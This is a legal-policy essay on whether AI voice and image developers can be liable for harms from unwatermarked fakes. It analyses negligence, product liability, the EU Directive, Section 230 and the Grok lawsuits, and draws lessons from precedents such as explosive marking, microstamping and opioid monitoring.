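Suppose a political consultant uses a company's voice generator to make a fake recording that harms a candidate. The obvious defendant is the consultant, who may be impossible to find or unable to pay. The candidate could instead sue the company for negligence, arguing that it should have marked the recording or supplied a detector that could recognise it. The candidate would first have to show that the recording came from this company, then prove that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates people for that kind of harm. Marking outputs gives victims evidence of where a recording came from, so a developer that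 marks nothing may never face a claim.

### The duty of care

American courts generally expect people whose activities create a risk of physical injury to take reasonable care. They are more reluctant to impose that duty when somebody has lost only money, because such losses can spread to huge numbers of people. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of families from their homes, and local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade. The Supreme Court of California decided in 2019 that the company owed the businesses no duty to prevent purely financial losses.

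The law also imposes no general duty to stop other people from doing wrong. Courts make exceptions, for example for someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk. The voice company would be in a similar position if it had already caught the consultant faking another politician's voice, but probably not if the consultant was just one of five million users.

Politicians face a further obstacle because a claim about a damaging falsehood is in substance a defamation claim. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), American public officials suing for defamation have had to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The same rule applies to candidates, and in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) the Supreme Court stopped a public figure from avoiding the rule by suing for emotional distress instead. The voice generator turned the script into speech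 automatically, so probably nobody at the company knew what the recording said or that it was false. An American candidate would therefore probably lose at this stage, though a private citizen would have a better chance.

### Was it careless to leave out the mark?

Suppose the court accepts that there was a duty. It must then decide whether the company was careless. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with nobody on board to save it. Judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

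B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more accurate to define P as how much the precaution would reduce the probability of harm.

Suppose the voice company's customers make 40 harmful fakes a year that pass as genuine, and each does $50,000 of harm, or $2 million in total. Marking every file and running a detector would cost $200,000 and would let platforms and reporters expose 30% of the fakes before they did any damage. The company was then negligent not to do so, because it could have prevented $600,000 of harm for $200,000. But if most deceivers evade the marks and only 5% of the fakes are exposed, marking prevents just $100,000 of harm, and leaving it out was reasonable. Leaving it out becomes negligent once marking would expose more than 10% of the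 fakes.

The candidate can also apply the formula to a single improvement. The company's existing watermark might fail when somebody re-records the audio. If a tougher one would have cost another $50,000 and exposed a further 4% of the fakes, preventing $80,000 of harm, the company was careless to keep the weaker one.

Nobody has reliable figures for most of these quantities, and jurors seldom do the arithmetic. In practice, courts look at what other firms do, which now helps the candidate because ElevenLabs and OpenAI both watermark audio. A company also can't escape liability simply by pointing to rivals that don't. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tug owners responsible for not carrying working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most tugs had none.

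### Causation through somebody else's lie

The candidate must next show that the mark would probably have made a difference. The mark would have had to survive what happened to the clip in the kitchen, and someone would have had to check the clip before the election. If the mark had a 50% chance of surviving and the clip then had a 60% chance of being checked in time, voters would have had only a 30% chance of getting a warning. Courts usually require more than 50%, so the claim would fail even if the company was plainly careless. Some courts compensate people for a lost chance, but mainly patients whose doctors missed a diagnosis. Even a timely warning would have removed only part of the harm, as in Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment.

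This has a perverse consequence. The worse watermarks are in general, the harder it is to blame any particular harm on a missing one.

The company will also argue that the consultant's lie caused the harm. American courts often accept that someone else's deliberate wrongdoing breaks the chain of causation, but not when the risk of that wrongdoing is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel with broken locks, for example, can still be liable for a burglary. The main reason to mark a cloned voice is that somebody may pass it off as real, so the consultant's lie shouldn't relieve the company of liability. After the fake Biden call, the company couldn't plausibly claim that the lie was unforeseeable either. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues more generally that companies' choices shape misuse in predictable ways.

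Even so, the company may owe only a small share of the damages, because many American states divide them by fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) presents mock jurors with cases of this kind. In one, an author emails an unpublished novel to a friend, who uploads it to an AI system for feedback. The system's developer trains on the file, the system reproduces passages from it, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal. If jurors assigned 20% of the fault to the developer in a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would owe $20,000. In the candidate's case, most jurors would presumably assign the consultant a much larger share of the fault.

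The last element is damage. The candidate would have to prove that the recording changed enough votes to alter the result, and then persuade a court to put a monetary value on the loss. Someone physically injured because of a fake would find this element much easier to prove.

### The generator as a defective product

Product liability can avoid some of these problems, because the claim is about the product and doesn't always require proof that its maker was careless. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. The most important ruling on chatbots so far came in 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit a mother brought after her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the design of the Character.AI app, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The parties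 agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the point. On the judge's reasoning, a missing watermark should count as a design problem, because it is missing regardless of what the recording says.

In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm. A plaintiff could easily propose a voice generator that marks its files, since competitors already sell one and its voices sound the same. But a candidate harmed by a fake recording would still have to show that marking the file would have prevented the harm, which may be hard. A generator that refused to clone a politician's voice without consent would have prevented the recording from being made. A good lawyer would probably build the case on that alternative, though the company could reply that it would also block parodies.

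A claim for failure to warn looks weaker. Manufacturers must warn users about dangers the users may not know of, and the consultant knew what the recording was for. The listeners needed the warning, but an instruction manual would never have reached them. The claim makes more sense against the maker of a detector. If a tool reports "no watermark found" without stating that re-recording can destroy a watermark, a newspaper that relies on the result and publishes a fake has a legitimate complaint.

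Some duties continue after a sale. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts consult, says that a seller must give a later warning if four conditions hold:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, who probably don't know about the risk.
- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
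- The risk is serious enough to justify the effort.

The restatement treats constant monitoring as too burdensome for most sellers, with prescription drugs as the main exception. German courts are stricter. In 1986, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that manufacturers must also watch for dangers that arise when people combine their products with other firms' accessories. The case concerned a Honda motorcyclist who died in 1978 in an accident involving such an accessory. By analogy, a voice company might have to keep track of new software that destroys its watermark. German law also protects personality rights, which include control over one's own voice, so the candidate might have a claim there even without physical injury. Courts have not yet ruled on such a claim against a developer that left out a watermark.

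Neither the American nor the German duty would require the company to find the kitchen recording. A car maker has to investigate reports that its brakes fail, but it doesn't have to know where every car is. Similarly, a developer would have to study how its generator and marks work in general, which it could do using test files, complaints and published research.

### The EU's new product liability rules

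The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes clear that software is a product, including when people use it online, and that its developer is a manufacturer. The new rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Germany's revised Product Liability Act is due to take effect on the same day, as McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* notes. Older voice generators stay under the 1985 rules, but an update that substantially modifies one can bring it under the new rules.

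In some ways, the Directive favors victims. A generator is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can reasonably expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced when someone else's wrongdoing contributes to the harm, so the company couldn't lower its liability by blaming the consultant. A claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the company, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A developer that still controls its software can also be liable for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Products meant to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, may be defective because they fail to do so, and this rule might cover a detector that misses an obvious fake.

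The company could contest the claim. A media file isn't a product under the Directive, so the candidate would have to show a defect in the generator, not in the recording. Courts consider foreseeable misuse, but the Directive's examples are inattentive workers and children, and a judge might decide that election fraud is too different. The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, but this defence shouldn't help because the weakness of audio watermarks is well known.

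The bigger problem for the candidate is the list of recoverable damage. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Purely financial losses and invasions of privacy don't give rise to a claim by themselves, and only natural persons can be victims. Most harm from fakes therefore falls outside the Directive:

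| Harm from an unmarked fake | Recoverable under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| The candidate's damaged reputation and lost votes | No |
| Savings that a pensioner sends to a fraudster with a cloned voice | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The $25 million that Arup lost after the deepfaked video call | No, because Arup is a company and the loss is purely financial |
| Diagnosed depression after somebody circulates a sexual deepfake | Yes, if a defect in the generator caused it |
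| Injury from following a fake recording of a doctor's advice | Yes, on the same condition |

The victim with depression could also claim for therapy, lost income and, where national law allows it, suffering. The pensioner and the candidate would need another basis for their claims. People can claim for non-financial harm under data protection law, and a voice is personal data, but such a claim would concern the company's use of the voice, not the missing mark.

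In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make ordinary fault-based claims easier to win. Those claims can cover financial and reputational harm if national law does. In some cases, courts would have presumed a link between a developer's fault and what its AI system did. That presumption would probably have helped the candidate only a little, because nobody disputes that the generator made the recording, and the difficulty is proving that the missing mark led to the damage.

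The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split in October over whether to revive it. Socialist and Green members want AI firms to be liable like other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, but the Act's fines do not compensate victims such as a defrauded pensioner. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses another gap, how to divide responsibility among the several companies that may be behind one AI system.

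### Suing because the developer broke a marking law

In California, a victim probably can't skip most of these arguments by suing directly over a developer's failure to mark an output as the law requires. The AI Transparency Act lets public officials sue for penalties but doesn't mention claims by victims, and the state's courts allow such claims only when the legislature intended them.

The breach could still help in a negligence case. California courts presume carelessness when a defendant has broken a statute, if the statute was meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred and to protect people like the victim. The candidate would also have to prove causation and recoverable damage. The state's unfair competition law lets people who have lost money sue over a company's illegal business practices, but they can usually recover only money that the defendant took from them, and the voice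 company took nothing from the candidate.

The EU's AI Act doesn't create a right to compensation, but national law may. German law allows damages for the breach of a statute that protects individuals, and these can include purely financial losses. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU decided that the rules on approving vehicles protected individual car buyers as well as the public. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which had rejected claims based on those rules, then awarded buyers of some diesel cars between 5% and 15% of the purchase price.

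A German court could take the same view of Article 50(2). The pensioner would then have a better claim than the candidate, because the article exists to help people recognise AI content and the pensioner failed to recognise it, while the candidate knew the recording was fake. Until a court rules on this, a private claim in Germany is possible but very uncertain.

### American cases on sexual images and defamation

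Most of the prominent American lawsuits about harmful AI images concern Grok, xAI's chatbot, which people used to make sexual images of real women and children. Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* examines her case as a test of design defect law. A proposed class action followed eight days later in California. Its central allegation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026), is that xAI knew of the danger and chose to profit from it.

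According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, one plaintiff suing xAI posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and found the next day that Grok had altered it and published the result. Another plaintiff, who isn't alleged to have used X, says that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor, and the images never appeared on X. She learned of his arrest from somebody else. xAI asked the judge to pause the case or move it to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue. The judge refused, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports, so the case continues in California.

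More claims have followed. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, August 2026) listed a class action on behalf of five children and suits by two Arkansas families and a British member of parliament. It also noted that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, had set aside over half a billion dollars for these and other legal claims. xAI says it forbids such images, and it has tried to shift responsibility to users. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child abuse material with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

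These cases could establish that developers must pay for harmful outputs, but they may have little bearing on marks. Grok published many of the images itself, so nobody needed a detector to trace them, and a sexual image can humiliate somebody even if everyone knows it is fake. Nobody outside xAI could easily have found the father's images, but a watermark wouldn't have helped there either, because he had no reason to submit them to a detector.

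Minnesota has banned services that "nudify" pictures of identifiable people. xAI challenged the ban, but a federal judge left it in force on 4 September. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026), the judge didn't decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment, so a court could still strike it down.

Defamation claims have had less success in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist hadn't believed the story, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, and they settled in August 2025 before any ruling. People who hear the kitchen recording get no warning like the one in *Walters*, so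 a developer might be more exposed to liability when its output circulates without a label than when its own chatbot makes the same false statement.

### Section 230 and who created the recording

An American developer may try to end the case early by invoking Section 230. But that section covers only information that someone else provided, and a company loses the protection if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

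The voice company would say that the consultant supplied the script and chose the voice, and that it only provided a neutral tool. The candidate would say that the company's system produced every sound in the recording. The candidate has the better argument, because the synthetic voice is what makes the script deceptive. But Swift (2026) noted in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* that when the Grok scandal broke, courts hadn't settled whether a generative model creates content or just hosts it. The question was still open in March, when three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, called their suit a possible test case.

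Two rulings that month suggest how courts may divide such cases. Both concerned Facebook advertisements for fraudulent investments in Chinese penny stocks. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that in *Bouck* the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text. In *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, the court accepted the defence. If courts follow that division, a voice company would be more exposed to liability than the social network that carries its recordings. *Bouck* is weak support, though, because the judge was assuming that the allegations were true and dismissed the case in June on other grounds.

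People on X ask Grok whether viral videos are real, and Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, argues that this makes the law harder to apply. If Grok wrongly labeled the kitchen recording as real, xAI could hardly describe that answer as the consultant's speech. The same is true of a wrong result from a developer's detector.

A developer may now have to spend more on lawyers even if it eventually wins. In August the federal appeals court for the western states decided in *California v. Meta* that a company can't appeal immediately when a judge rejects its Section 230 defence. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that this turns protection from being sued into only a defence against liability. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) expects long and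 costly cases as a result.

### Why it can be safer not to look

What the company knew matters under all of these rules. A company that knows about a particular fake and ignores it may owe a duty of care, look reckless in a defamation case, or count as helping the wrongdoer. Knowing only that some customers misuse its product carries much less legal risk. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies hadn't aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the Islamic State group was among their users.

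Courts punish people who deliberately avoid the truth, but the standard is high. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required both a belief that a fact was very probably true and deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A voice company that has never built a search tool probably meets neither requirement.

Suppose a company spends $200,000 searching for its outputs and finds 100 harmful fakes. It gets 90 of them labelled or removed in time, but acts too slowly on the other ten and pays $50,000 for each, bringing its total bill to $700,000. A rival that also produced 100 harmful fakes never searches for them, and all 100 cause harm. It pays nothing, because none of its victims can prove that it knew.

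A public detector can create the same problem. When a reporter submits the kitchen recording and gets a match, the company has a record that a clone of the candidate's voice is circulating. It may delete such records immediately, and it will have a good privacy reason to do so. xAI says it has suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the American centre for missing and exploited children this year, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). These figures are evidence that xAI looks for abuse, but a plaintiff could also use them to show that xAI knew how common the abuse was.

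*Bouck* points to one way of reducing this problem. A plaintiff who accuses a platform of helping with false advertising has to show that the platform knew what its AI tool was doing. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, explain that a plaintiff who sues the platform as the creator of the advertisement would need to show only that the platform supplied the tool. If courts treated developers as creators, ignorance would protect them less, but they would also be liable for many frauds that no reasonable precaution could have stopped.

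### Safe harbours and presumptions

Early internet services could increase their risk of liability by moderating content. A federal court ruled in 1991 that CompuServe, which didn't review what it carried, wasn't liable for a defamatory newsletter. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the following year, in part so that services could moderate without this risk. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, intermediaries similarly don't lose their protection just because they look for illegal content in good faith. Neither law clearly protects AI developers if they count as creators of their models' outputs.

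A safe harbour could fill this gap by preventing courts from using a developer's good-faith detection work against it. In the example above, this would cut the careful company's bill from $700,000 to $200,000. The careless rival would still pay nothing, so the safe harbour would make searching less risky without making it worthwhile. The protection should also have conditions. In 2017, the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes proposed that platforms keep their Section 230 protection only if they take reasonable steps against unlawful uses. For a developer, reasonable steps could mean marking its outputs, supplying an independently tested detector and responding quickly to credible reports of harm. A company that confirmed the kitchen recording was fake and then ignored the candidate's calls would lose the protection.

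If a developer illegally left out a watermark, a court could presume that the mark would have survived and that somebody would have found it in time to prevent the harm. The developer could rebut this by showing, for example, that no available watermark would have lasted until the harm occurred. This presumption seems fair because the developer's own breach is the reason nobody can test what the mark would have done.

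It would be less fair to presume that an unmarked recording came from a particular company. Five voice companies might have left out their marks, and at most one of them made the recording. The candidate should have to produce some evidence of its origin, like Pindrop's analysis of the Biden call, before the company has to open its logs.

The two proposals work best together. The law would protect developers that mark their outputs and respond to reports, and apply a presumption against those that break the marking rules. Neither proposal should depend on whether a developer searches other companies' platforms. Because neither would change which kinds of harm the law compensates, legislators could also let anyone whose voice or face appears in a deceptive fake claim a fixed sum from a developer that illegally left it unmarked, much as American copyright law lets some owners claim set amounts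 without proving their losses. The sum would have to be modest, because the consultant is still the main wrongdoer.

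## Precedents from other industries

Other industries have had to deal with what happens to their products after sale, some for decades. Their experience is a better guide to what a voice company might achieve than arguments about fairness alone.

Product stewardship means that everyone who makes, sells or uses a product helps to limit the harm it does over its whole life, often voluntarily. Extended producer responsibility is stricter and makes the producer responsible for the product even after the customer has thrown it away. According to the OECD's *Extended producer responsibility*, such a policy shifts the work or the cost from municipalities to the producer and gives the producer a reason to design better products. The OECD's *Extended Producer Responsibility* (2016) counted about 400 schemes worldwide. The OECD's *New aspects of EPR* notes that the schemes mostly cover electronics,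 packaging, vehicles and tyres, and describes a debate about extending them to other products and other kinds of harm.

A fake recording is like a waste product in that the voice generator company collects the subscription fee while strangers have to deal with the recording. But people want to get rid of waste, whereas the political consultant wanted as many people as possible to hear the kitchen recording. The analogy therefore needs testing against particular cases, and some of the best ones don't involve waste.

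### Detection agents in plastic explosives

On 21 December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The bombers had hidden Semtex, a plastic explosive with very little smell, in a radio cassette player. In 1991, governments agreed on the *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* through ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation.

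States that join the convention on plastic explosives must ban the manufacture of these explosives without a detection agent, a chemical that gives off enough vapour for equipment to detect. The manufacturer adds the agent and pays for it, while airports and police check for it. The International Trade Centre's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* explains that they can use dogs or commercial detectors, so they don't need a secret key or the manufacturer's permission. Detecting most AI watermarks requires a secret key or the developer's permission.

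The treaty also sets a numerical standard, which the EU's Code of Practice does not. An explosive marked with the agent DMNB must contain at least 1% of it by mass. In 2005, governments raised this minimum from 0.1% without renegotiating the treaty, because the figure is in a technical annex. An amendment to the annex passes unless five or more states object within 90 days. The European Commission could set minimum detection rates for images, audio and text in a similar annex and raise them as watermarks improve.

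Piera Valdés (2025), who reviewed the treaty on marking plastic explosives for ICAO in *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur of the Legal Committee*, credits it with substantially reducing unmarked stocks. Most states that make plastic explosives have joined. The treaty had 156 parties when he wrote, and ICAO's *Chronological List of Ratifications and Other Depositary Activities* (2026) shows that Iran joined in June. But ICAO can't inspect factories or check that states have destroyed their old stocks. Armed forces had 15 years to deal with theirs. The latest full figures on national laws are from 2000, when only 50 states had legislation to implement the aviation security treaties.

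Terrorists have also turned to homemade explosives, which the treaty doesn't cover, just as someone who wants to deceive people can use an open-weight model. Airports now rely only partly on detection agents. Piera Valdés still considers the treaty the right response to the threat of its time. The treaty made the easiest material to misuse easier to find, and marking can't do much more than that for commercial AI systems.

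### A code on every cartridge

In microstamping, a laser engraves a tiny code on a pistol's firing pin, which stamps the code on the cartridge case with each shot. Police who find a case could then identify the gun without having it. *Microstamping Technology*, a paper by the advocacy group Coalition to Stop Gun Violence, celebrated California's October 2007 law requiring microstamping on new models of semi-automatic pistol from 2010. The requirement has still not produced a working system.

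The state didn't begin enforcing the law until 2013. Manufacturers said they couldn't comply, and *California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes. What Happens Next?* (Edwards, 2026) describes an effective freeze on new models. The industry sued in 2014. According to the Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation, a hunting lobby, the California Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2018 and left the law in place despite the difficulty of enforcing it.

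In 2023 the legislature replaced the requirement with a series of steps, which the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* lists with their dates. The department found the technology viable in July 2025 and had until July 2026 to fund at least one licensed producer of the parts. Edwards found no announcement that the department had done so. By July 2027 the department must decide whether the parts or the finished pistols are available. Dealers will have to sell microstamping pistols only if it decides that they are. That requirement would start in January 2028, more than 20 years after the first law.

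The evidence remains disputed. In August 2026, NIST, the US government's standards laboratory, sent Congress a review of the research. Cat Outdoors' *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol* reports that some studies found legible codes after up to 2,500 shots, but results varied with the gun and ammunition. Nobody had run a large, independent blind study, so NIST couldn't estimate real error rates. The technology's co-inventor puts the cost at $3 to $10 per gun, while industry representatives predict price rises of more than $200.

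NRA-ILA's *Commerce Dept. Explains Why Unconstitutional Microstamping is Also Ineffective* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that a small file or a sharpening stone can remove the code without disabling the gun. Owners can also replace the firing pin. NRA-ILA is the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, and both publications oppose the mandate. NIST also acknowledged favourable studies by California and New Jersey. Even so, the ease of removal is a serious problem, and open-weight models have a similar one because users can delete the watermarking step.

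California's original law is the closest precedent for the proposal by Knott and colleagues to make a model's release depend on a working detector. New pistol models stayed off the market while older ones without the code stayed on sale, so buyers were limited to older designs and police got no codes. A release condition for AI that exempted existing models could similarly leave the public using unmarked models for years. The EU was wise to require marks only as far as feasible and to give older systems a short deadline.

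AI developers also have an easier job than gun makers. They can add or improve a watermark on a hosted system with a software update, and the better image watermarks already have test results that microstamping lacks.

### Banknote detection and tracking dots

Some printers and image programs automatically check whether a picture shows a banknote, without anyone having to suspect it first. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group developed the system after the central bank governors of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, authorised the work in 2000. According to Currency News, the system uses a digital watermark in the banknote's artwork. Software that recognises the watermark blocks copying of the note.

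The central banks created the technology and gave it to manufacturers for free, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). Adobe built it into Photoshop in October 2003. The *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS* (2008), a confidential draft, describes voluntary cooperation by all the major inkjet manufacturers. It also tells everyone involved not to comment further on any company.

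It is hard to tell how much counterfeiting this has prevented. The US Secret Service found that inkjet and laser printers had produced about 60% of the fake money recovered in the country in 2013, compared with less than 1% in 1995. The 2013 share might have been higher without the system, but people still print many fake notes.

Banknotes are also unusually easy to protect because only a few authorities issue them, genuine notes carry the mark, and hardly anybody has a good reason to print a convincing copy. A politician's voice has no watermark, so a voice generator would need a list of protected voices and some way to allow parody. A bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) analysed in June would require 3D printers to check each file for gun designs before printing it. This is similarly difficult because there is no mark to look for, so the printers would have to assess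 the design itself, as a forensic detector does.

Colour laser printers are a more worrying precedent. Many cover each page with a faint grid of yellow dots that encodes the printer's serial number and often the time of printing. Manufacturers added the dots to help governments catch counterfeiters, and customers unknowingly paid for the toner. The public knew little about how the dots worked until 2005, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded those from one Xerox model. An investigator with a printed page can ask the manufacturer who bought the machine. Almost no public evidence shows how often this solves a crime.

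In 2017, the news site The Intercept published a secret American intelligence report with the printer's tracking dots still on its pages. The FBI said it had found the source, Reality Winner, through records of who had printed the report, so the dots may have made no difference. But they could expose a whistleblower whose employer kept no such records. In 2008, the European Commission acknowledged that the dots might violate the right to privacy. In 2018, researchers in Dresden released software that hides the code by adding more dots, which lets a careful counterfeiter avoid being traced while ordinary users remain traceable.

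The central banks' system only has to recognise a banknote. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that it doesn't track users and that independent tests found no effect on privacy. This is the group's own account, but it is plausible because the system can refuse to print a banknote without knowing who is at the computer. AI marks should likewise identify the AI system, not the customer. A watermark with a personal key for each user would repeat the privacy problem of the yellow dots.

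### Suspicious orders of opioids

American makers and distributors of opioid painkillers have had to watch for misuse since the early 1970s. Federal rules require them to run a system that detects suspicious orders, including orders of unusual size or frequency, and to report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The companies pay for this monitoring themselves. The pills don't need to be marked, because each order has a licensed buyer on record.

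The system for reporting suspicious drug orders failed badly. Distributors shipped nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years to a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. McKesson, one of the three largest distributors, paid about $13 million in 2008 over its failure to report suspicious orders, and $150 million in 2017 over further failures. In 2022 the three distributors and the manufacturer Johnson & Johnson finalised settlements worth up to $26 billion with states and local governments. The companies were well placed to notice the orders, but they made money by filling them.

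A smaller settlement, with the oxycodone manufacturer Mallinckrodt, is more relevant to AI. Mallinckrodt sold to distributors and had no direct dealings with most pharmacies. But distributors claimed discounts from it after reselling the pills, and those claims showed where the pills went. In 2017 Mallinckrodt paid $35 million and agreed to use this information to look for suspicious sales further down the supply chain. That comes close to a duty to search for one's products after sale, but the company was searching records it already had. The equivalent for a voice-cloning company would be noticing that one account had cloned 30 politicians in a week, rather than inspecting everybody's posts on a social network.

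A pharmacy could also divide its orders among several distributors so that each order looked normal. The DEA had the combined figures, but for years companies couldn't see how much their customers bought elsewhere. The 2022 settlement therefore requires the three distributors to pay for an independent clearinghouse that combines their data. A fraudster who spreads work across several AI services creates the same problem, but pooling data on what people write or say would be far more intrusive than pooling pill orders.

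Strict monitoring has also had drawbacks. Since the settlement, pharmacists have complained that distributors' automatic limits keep medicines from patients who need them. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would probably be just as cautious and refuse many harmless requests.

### Collecting electronic waste

Televisions and phones are the standard example of extended producer responsibility. In the EU, each product carries its producer's name or mark and a crossed-out bin symbol. Households take old devices to a shop or collection point, and producers pay for collection and recycling. This resembles a duty on AI developers to have their outputs labelled where they appear, since in both cases the producer is responsible for what is done with products that other people now hold.

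Few producers do this alone. Sorting old phones by brand would cost more than it was worth, so producers join a collective body that handles everyone's waste and usually charges each member according to how much it sells. These bodies have raised a lot of money for recycling, and the OECD credits extended producer responsibility with higher recovery rates. But although EU countries have generally had to collect 65% of the average weight sold over the previous three years since 2019, they collected only about 40% in 2022. Worldwide, the United Nations' e-waste monitor estimates that documented collection and recycling covered only 22% of that year's electronic waste. Many devices stay in drawers or go to scrap dealers who don't report them.

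A collection target for AI outputs would make even less sense, because nobody could count the copies. Collective funding is a more useful precedent. Developers could share the cost of testing laboratories, or of a tool that queries all their detectors, in proportion to their revenue. European producers also share the cost of handling discarded devices sold before August 2005, even if the original maker no longer exists. A common fund could similarly keep a detector running after the voice company went bankrupt.

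Charging everyone the same rate removes the incentive to design better products, which is the second of the OECD's two features. A phone maker whose fee depends only on how much it sells saves nothing by making its phones easier to recycle. Some countries now charge less for better designs. An AI levy could likewise give a discount to developers whose marks do well in independent tests.

### Reports of side effects

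Clinical trials are often too small to reveal rare side effects, so drug companies have to keep monitoring medicines after approval. Monitoring makes it harder for a company to remain ignorant of the harm it causes, though it is a lesser obligation than paying for that harm. In the United States, a company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days of learning of it. Doctors and patients provide many of the reports, companies pay staff to process them, and the FDA looks for patterns.

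Under European rules, drug companies should regularly check the websites and social media pages they run. They don't have to search other sites, but they must assess any possible side effect they come across there. The same division would work well for AI. Google would check public posts on YouTube, and a voice company without a platform would investigate when a candidate reported a fake.

Under American rules, a company's report is also not necessarily an admission that its drug caused the harm. This partly removes the legal incentive a company can have not to look for harms. AI developers have no comparable protection.

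Reporting misses many drug side effects, though. A 2006 review of 37 studies found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before a clinical trial in 2004 confirmed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Individual reports couldn't easily establish this, because many people who never took Vioxx also have heart attacks. The FDA has since built a system that searches insurance and medical records for links between drugs and side effects.

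Complaints about AI fakes are likely to be even less complete, because people who are fooled by a fake don't know there is anything to report. So regulators would also need independent tests, such as Indicator's audits of how often platforms label AI content.

### Why the tobacco treaty excludes the industry

The tobacco treaty is the most important precedent for who should control a detection system. Smugglers profit by selling cigarettes without paying tax. The World Health Organization's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, adopted in 2012 and in force since 2018, requires each state to set up a tracing system. Every packet must have a unique code linked to details such as where and when it was made, its first buyer and its intended market. Génération Sans Tabac's *Status of the tobacco product tracking and tracing system* quotes the treaty's definition of tracing,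 under which the authorities, or people acting for them, reconstruct the packet's route.

Tobacco manufacturers put the tracing codes on packets, and states may make them pay for the whole system. But a state may not delegate its own tracing duties to the industry, and officials may deal with the industry only as far as strictly necessary. Tobacco Tactics' *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* attributes these limits to an "irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and those of public health. The Protocol's preamble, reproduced by the European Commission (2015), refers to an earlier commitment to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests.

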